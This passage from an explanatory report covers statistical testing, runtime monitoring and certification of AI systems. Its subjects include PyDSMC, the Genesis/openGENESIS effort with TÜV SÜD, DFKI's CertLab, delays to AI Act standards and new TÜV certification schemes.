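They also ran a stress test in which half of all speed changes failed. Even a perfect driver sometimes crashes on a road that slippery, so they calculated the best achievable result for comparison. The network matched it only near the goal line. This comparison is a fair way to judge a policy because it separates the network's mistakes from bad luck.

### How many runs are enough?

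Let p be the true probability of a crash, and let q be the share of n independent runs that end in one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often q can be misleading:

P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the error someone is willing to accept. To keep the right-hand side at or below a chosen risk δ, n must satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The numerator is ln 40, about 3.689, and the denominator is 0.0002. Dividing gives 18,444.4, so 18,445 runs are enough.

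The method's main advantage is that its formula includes neither the number of states nor the size of the network. The largest track that Gros and colleagues studied had almost 150 million states, yet the number of runs they needed per starting square hardly grew with the size of the map. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases the number of runs only to 26,492, but reducing the error to 0.001 increases it to more than 1.8 million.

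Rare failures are therefore hard to rule out. Even if none of the 18,445 runs ends in a crash, Hoeffding's bound allows a crash rate of up to one per cent. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes lowers the limit to about 0.02 per cent, or one crash in 5,000 trips, which is still far too high for a real car.

The 95 per cent confidence level applies to each estimate separately, so on a map with 400 starting squares about 20 estimates could be off by more than the stated error. The result also holds only for the simulated environment. In the stress test, the researchers changed only the chance that a speed change fails, and the earlier crash rates no longer applied to the same network. More runs would not have helped, because Hoeffding's inequality does not measure whether the simulated road resembles a real one.

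### Training where the policy is weak

Estimates like these can also guide training. In *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) interrupt training at regular intervals, divide the possible starting states into regions, and use statistical model checking on one representative state from each. The algorithm then starts more training runs in the regions where the policy did badly. Suppose training runs start equally often in two regions, and the policy reaches the goal 90 per cent of the time from the first and 40 per cent from the second. The shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.6, so about six in seven of the next runs start in the second region. A small constant ensures that no region drops out completely. In another version, the algorithm replays stored experience from weak regions more often.

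On Racetrack, this reduced the variance of the score across the map by up to about 40 per cent compared with standard training, and slightly improved the average. The comparison uses the best of several training runs for each method. In their other benchmark, a grid with six moving obstacles, the evaluation uses only one arrangement of the obstacles for each square where the agent starts, so it could miss a dangerous arrangement.

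*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that removes the need for a wide choice of starting states. The algorithm stores interesting states it has visited and restarts training from them. It favours states with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best result seen nearby and the policy's current one, so it spends less time on states where little improvement is possible. On one example map, the policy reached the goal with probability 0.74, against 0.65 for a rival method that also restarts from stored states and 0.5 for standard training. The paper's averages leave out training runs in which the agent never found the goal. The method also deliberately puts the policy in danger to improve it, which is acceptable in a simulator but unwise on a road.

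### PyDSMC

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the original method requires a formal model that a computer can execute. Most AI researchers don't have one, but they do have a simulator, usually one that follows a standard interface called Gymnasium. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, from DFKI, Saarland University and the University of Twente, present a free tool that works with any such simulator. Its download page, PyPI's *PyDSMC*, has a version from July 2026.

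A user specifies a property, such as "the run ends in a crash", together with an error bound and a confidence level. PyDSMC runs the simulation until the estimate is precise enough, or reports how precise it is when time runs out.

In their first experiments, Gros and colleagues examined the common practice in AI research of judging an agent by its training curve. They measured performance separately throughout training and found that the curve mostly lay outside the confidence interval of the measured value. An agent picked at the curve's peak could be far from the best one available. The two differ because the agent makes random moves during training in order to explore, and its policy keeps changing while the scores are collected. They also looked for cases in which the curve was good enough, and found a few.

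They then evaluated agents on eight benchmarks. In a grid world with moving obstacles, the agent hardly ever collided with anything, but it reached the goal in only 49 per cent of runs and took 112 steps on average. They concluded that it often stood still until time ran out, a failure that the collision rate alone would not have revealed.

By default, PyDSMC uses standard approximations, which need fewer runs than "sound" methods but can overstate how certain a result is. Sound methods guarantee the stated confidence. If an agent succeeds in all of 1,000 runs, the standard interval is 100 to 100 per cent, which implies that failure is impossible. The published results include such an interval for a toy car that has to climb a hill. The sound interval for the same 1,000 successes starts at about 99.6 per cent. Gros and colleagues recommend sound methods for safety-critical uses, so it would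 be safer to make them the default.

Both 2025 papers acknowledge funding from toCERTAIN, so it has supported more than the vocabulary paper that DFKI lists for it. PyDSMC is a better example of a guarantee, as CERTAIN uses the term, than most of what the centre showed in Hannover.

### Checking a system while it runs

Simulations and proofs are done before a system is in use. In *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Peter Fettke (DFKI and Saarland University) and Wolfgang Reisig (Humboldt University in Berlin) consider what happens afterwards. They use "trust by design" to mean a proof that software has its specified properties, a narrower sense than Meyer-Vitali's. They argue that such a proof is not enough once people and devices take part. If an employee breaks a rule or a sensor fails, the company will do the wrong thing even though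 its software is correct.

Their alternative, continuous trust, relies on comparing three things: what happens in the world, observations of it (such as log entries), and a formal model of what should happen. Ideally every process appears in all three, but the other six combinations are also possible. For example, a process may take place and appear in the log although the model forbids it, or it may take place without anyone recording it.

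The worked example is a shop's refund department with four rules. Only staff authorised for an article may decide claims about it, nobody may decide their own claim, a claim may be transferred at most once, and every claim must end in approval or rejection. Eve and Bob are authorised for hats, and Bob and Leo for shirts.

A customer called Brown wants a refund for a hat, and the log shows that the department has chosen Leo to decide. The model contains no process in which Leo decides a claim about a hat, so an observer who compares the log with the model can see the violation. If the log arrives promptly, the observer sees the violation before Leo has approved anything. The comparison would work just as well if Leo were a neural network, because it depends only on what Leo does.

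Fettke and Reisig assume in the example that the observations are correct. But if Leo decided the claim while logged in as Eve, the log would show Eve deciding about a hat, which the model allows, and the observer would have no reason to suspect a violation. The paper also states that an observer can detect any process that breaks the rules. This cannot be true of unobserved processes, which are one of the paper's own categories.

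No log can show that the fourth rule has been broken, because the department may still decide an open claim later. A deadline of, say, 14 days would make the rule checkable. Fettke and Reisig acknowledge that observations are never complete and that tools would have to keep checking as evidence comes in. Those tools do not exist yet, and the paper reports no trial in a working company. The demonstration so far covers a shop with three employees and two articles.

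## Certification: work with TÜV SÜD, security evaluators and standards bodies

Certification requires more than good tests. A company that wants a certificate for its skin-cancer classifier needs requirements that someone else has set in advance and an assessor accredited for this kind of work, because a laboratory that is good at checking the electrical safety of medical lamps may know nothing about sampling photographs. The certificate has to state which version of the program it covers, for which patients and with which camera. It also needs a rule for updates, because if the company retrains the network every month, last year's certificate covers a version that is no longer in use.

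DFKI has worked on parts of this problem for years, mostly with partners. Its most ambitious attempt concerned self-driving cars.

### Genesis: a driving test for algorithms

In 2018, DFKI and TÜV SÜD, one of the organisations that inspect German cars for roadworthiness, announced a platform called Genesis. DFKI's *“TÜV” certification for Autonomous Cars* describes it as an open, non-proprietary platform for continuously validating AI modules in autonomous vehicles. According to Hannover Messe, users would upload their data and modules, which would go through virtual traffic and then a practical test. The results would contribute to a certificate.

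Experts at TÜV SÜD estimated that a car's AI has to master about 100 million situations for each automated driving feature. Simulation makes this number manageable. At ten seconds per situation, one computer would need about 32 years, but a thousand computers would need about 12 days. It is harder to know whether the list includes the situations that matter and whether the simulated situations resemble those on real streets.

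DFKI was to supply the scenes. Dangerous situations are too rare and too varied for test drives to record enough of them, so DFKI's researchers planned to generate them. They would first model how pedestrians behave when they have a particular intention, such as catching a bus that is already turning the corner. They would then turn that behaviour into movement, since someone who means to stop at the kerb approaches it differently from someone who doesn't. Finally, they would calculate what the car's sensors, such as a front radar, would register. REACT, a project with funding from the federal research ministry, was to do this work and lay the foundation for Genesis within three years.

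Peter Liggesmeyer of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE proposed another approach at the time, in which conventional software would monitor the AI and stop the car at the roadside if the AI failed. An assessor could then concentrate on the conventional software, which is much easier to check, although it would still have to detect the failure.

### From pixels to pedestrians

Christian Müller, who ran DFKI's competence centre for autonomous driving and later co-headed CERTAIN, described the technical difficulty in slides for the new partnership. In *The GAP Between AI Development and Automotive Safety Criteria*, he explains that AI developers and car engineers measure different things.

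A developer might report a network's "mean intersection over union" on camera images. For each kind of object, the developer divides the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labels assign to it by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, then averages the results over all kinds. If an image contains two pedestrians, one nearby who fills 9,900 pixels and one further away who fills 100, a network that labels the first perfectly and misses the second entirely still scores 99 per cent for pedestrians.

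A safety engineer wants to know, for example, whether the car can rule out a collision with pedestrians and cyclists in 99.99 per cent of cases. Müller's two intermediate measurements are how many objects the network reliably recognises and whether everyone the car might hit is recognised early enough.

He found that the existing safety standards did not close this gap. ISO 26262 deals with danger from faulty hardware and software, but it could not by itself guarantee the desired level of safety for AI-based functions. SOTIF, a newer specification, deals with danger from the limitations of a system that is working as designed. Its analyses only partly fitted AI, and it covered driver assistance only up to the level at which a person must still supervise the car. Manufacturers also expected that assessors would have to test AI modules without seeing how they work internally.

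Müller proposed contract-based design, in which a module carries a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. For example, a contract might specify that in daylight, the module takes less than 0.3 seconds to report any pedestrian who is within 40 metres and at least half visible. The guarantee doesn't apply on a foggy night, so another part of the car has to detect the fog. This approach resembles the modular engineering that Meyer-Vitali later recommended, and it suits certification well because the assumptions define the scope of the guarantee. Müller left open how to find the right assumptions, how to express safety goals as guarantees, and how to test them systematically. He thought openGENESIS, the working group that grew out of Genesis, was the place to work on these questions.

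### What became of openGENESIS and REACT

The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, provided the legal structure for the partnership. Its *OpenGENESIS Meeting Munich* (2018) lists TÜV SÜD, DFKI and the companies AImotive and iMotion as proposers of the working group. The group first met in Munich in April 2019 and officially began in July. Matthis Eicher, a safety expert at TÜV SÜD, chaired the steering committee. His mailing-list message, *openGENESIS*, lists the founding members as DFKI, iMotion, Incenda AI and TÜV SÜD.

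The group wanted to develop methods for assessing AI in autonomous driving, help authorities with approval, and share an open data set. Its Eclipse Foundation wiki, *OpenGENESIS WG*, lists only DFKI, Incenda AI and TÜV SÜD as members. It lists Bosch and Intel Labs as interested parties, along with iMotion, which had moved to that list.

The wiki has one established project, on labelling data, with Incenda AI and TÜV SÜD as participants. Before a network can learn from street scenes, people or software have to mark what is in them. If a label is wrong, the network may learn the mistake, and a tester may count a correct answer as wrong. If two per cent of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, a perfect program scores only 98 per cent, and a program that has learned the same mistakes can score higher. The project's white paper, last dated August 2020, describes the life of a machine learning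 system from first idea to decommissioning and recommends steps for producing good labels. The paper is useful groundwork for any certificate, but an assessor could not use it to pass or fail a driving module.

The members had planned monthly online meetings. The wiki records none between November 2019 and July 2020, when the steering committee acknowledged that the group was not very active. It tried a restart, but "the effort was not successful", according to the *openGENESIS Working Group Termination Announcement*, which the Eclipse Foundation sent to the mailing list on 11 August 2021. The stated reason for the termination was inactivity, which is not evidence against Müller's technical proposal. The group never turned that proposal into a project.

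DFKI's project page, *REACT*, describes the project's aims but gives no results, so it is unclear how many of the planned scenes DFKI produced or whether anyone tested a driving module with them. No Genesis certificate appears to exist.

### CertLab

DFKI has much longer experience in assessing IT security. According to DFKI's *CertLab*, it has operated a facility for evaluating the security of IT products in critical infrastructures for almost 20 years. The Laboratory for Certification and Digital Sovereignty (CertLab), headed by Roland Vogt, is meant to build on this experience.

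CertLab aimed to promote certification criteria for AI and their use. The criteria are meant to protect the security, privacy and autonomy of everyone an AI system affects. They focus especially on whether people can control and explain the system and whether it is stable, safe and fair.

Some existing evaluation skills also apply to AI. An evaluator who checks whether a card terminal ever sends a PIN unencrypted knows how to follow an agreed method, document each step and disagree with a manufacturer. They could also examine whether an attacker can tamper with the skin-cancer program. But the laboratory would need representative photographs and people who understand sampling to judge how often the program misses melanomas.

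DFKI calls CertLab an "Accredited Laboratory", but does not say in its description who accredited the lab or for which tests. Accreditation covers particular kinds of work, and the experience DFKI describes is in IT security, so the phrase does not show that CertLab is accredited to assess AI. DFKI describes the AI criteria as a plan and does not report that CertLab has assessed any AI system. Like CERTAIN, CertLab could not certify DFKI's own systems.

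### Standards bodies and outside partners

Standards bodies matter because laboratories should not each have to invent their own criteria. In the Genesis announcement, DFKI said that it was involved in defining standards at the engineers' association IEEE, the German standards institute DIN and the international body ISO, and that the Genesis consortium took part in the new AI committees at DIN and ISO. The announcement names no committee, delegate or document, so it is unclear whether DFKI's staff drafted a standard or commented on others' drafts.

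More than 570 experts helped write Germany's roadmap for AI standards while the AI Act was still a draft. The summary, DIN's *German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence (2nd Edition)*, identifies 116 needs for standards. It lists contributors by sector, with 16 per cent from research and 13 per cent from universities, but does not name individuals or credit DFKI with any part.

Two of the roadmap's six main recommendations directly concern certification. One is to create a general certification programme based on reliable and reproducible tests. The other is to set conditions under which changed versions of medical systems that keep learning may go into use automatically. For the skin-cancer program, such a condition might be that each retrained version does at least as well as the previous one in every group of patients. But if the developers use the same test photographs every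 month, they will gradually select versions that happen to suit those photographs, so someone independent has to keep supplying new ones.

CERTAIN's outside ties are easier to document because its website includes statements from its partners. Vera Sikes says the BSI supports research and development of the kind CERTAIN does. Lionel Scremin of IRT SystemX, which coordinated the large French research programme Confiance.ai, expects the cooperation to produce solutions ready for deployment. Both express support, but neither mentions a joint criterion or a system the partners have assessed together. The website does not list Z-Inspection, an initiative for assessing trustworthy AI in practice, among CERTAIN's partners.

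### The AI Act and the missing standards

The AI Act should eventually settle what assessors of high-risk systems have to check. Its strict rules were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amendment approved by the European Parliament in June 2026 (*AI Act*) postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

Late standards were one reason for the delay. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and European standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard receives a "presumption of conformity". The provider still has to comply with the law, but it can point to a shared method instead of justifying its own in detail, as Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026).

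The European Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the others, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). A quality management standard covers how the maker of the skin-cancer program organises its work, for instance who has to approve a new version, but sets no limit on how many melanomas the program may miss.

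Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that legislators only postponed the deadline and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. People can reasonably disagree about whether the demands are excessive. She is right that a later date solves nothing by itself, because manufacturers need the remaining standards well before the deadline to leave time for work such as collecting biopsy-confirmed photographs.

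### Certificates on sale

TÜV AUSTRIA has been developing an audit catalogue, TRUSTED AI, since 2019 with the Johannes Kepler University Linz, and later also with a software research centre in Hagenberg. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, its core requirements are that the provider define the area of use in precise statistical terms, that the program reach minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and that a statistical test on independent samples from that area confirm this performance. The catalogue also covers secure software development, ethics and data protection.

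The auditors have already applied the catalogue to systems in use, and report several recurring mistakes. One is data leakage, where information from the test data slips into training. With the skin-cancer program, this could happen if one photograph of a mole were in the training data and another of the same mole were in the test data. The program would then recognise the mole instead of diagnosing it, and its score would be too high. Other providers had defined the area of use badly, neglected biases or had no way to detect changed conditions.

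Germany's TÜV organisations are close behind. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* announced a joint certificate for the end of the year. By late November, TÜV-Verband was giving 2027 as the start of regular operation. The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege. TÜV AI.Lab, one of the developers of the MISSION KI standard, designed three separate certificates, which Hesse (2026) describes in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*:

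| Certificate | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | checks basic quality and safety requirements for AI below the high-risk level |
| AI Risk Coverage | assesses the risks of a particular use, and examines documents and the site to see how the provider limits them |
| AI Assurance | also tests selected properties of the system, such as how it copes with unexpected inputs |

Only AI Assurance is described as including tests of how the system behaves. A hospital that sees "TÜV-certified" on a brochure should therefore ask which certificate the company has and which properties the assessor tested. None of the three replaces the assessment that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

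### Certify now or wait?

Michael Weberberger manages TRUSTIFAI, the joint venture behind the Austrian scheme. In a TÜV AUSTRIA press release, he says that companies need not wait for finished standards and that trust comes from verifiable evidence, not self-assessment. He sells the service, and the offerings listed in the same release range from an initial review of weaknesses to the certificate itself, so it is important to know who prepared a system and who judged it. His argument still has some force, because companies already use these systems and an outside assessor with an imperfect catalogue will catch mistakes that the developers have missed.

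The case for waiting is that nobody can yet measure some of the properties a certificate would cover. Bisconti and Galisai make this case well, although they still want standards. Many benchmarks reward superficial patterns, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. Some models give different answers to the same question. Bias and the potential for manipulation depend so much on context that a single score is not very informative. Providers also update their models often, and repeating a full evaluation each time may cost too much.

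A certificate also loses much of its value if a second competent laboratory would have refused it. Laboratories can disagree even on a simple measurement. Under the illustrative rule for the skin-cancer program, the whole 95 per cent interval for the detection rate must lie above 85 per cent. With 200 melanomas, the program passes if it finds 180 and fails if it finds 179. If the true rate is exactly 90 per cent, two laboratories that each collected their own 200 melanomas would reach opposite verdicts about half the time, without either making a mistake. With 1,000 melanomas each, both would almost always pass the program. A standard can prevent much of this disagreement by fixing the sample size as well as the threshold.

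Bisconti and Galisai propose to define reproducibility similarly. The properties that laboratories measure would have to stay stable when the laboratories vary the conditions in a controlled way, but the outputs would not have to be identical. General standards would set out the methods, and separate profiles for medicine, transport and other fields would set the thresholds. Providers would decide in advance which changes to a system require a new assessment. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, but certifiers do need experience, which they can only gain by starting to carry out real audits.

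There is little reason to delay certifying the skin-cancer program. Its task is narrow, biopsies provide the correct diagnoses, and an assessor can specify which patients and which version of the program the result covers. For a general-purpose language model, a certifier could reasonably approve only particular applications, and would have to re-examine each one whenever the provider replaced the underlying model.
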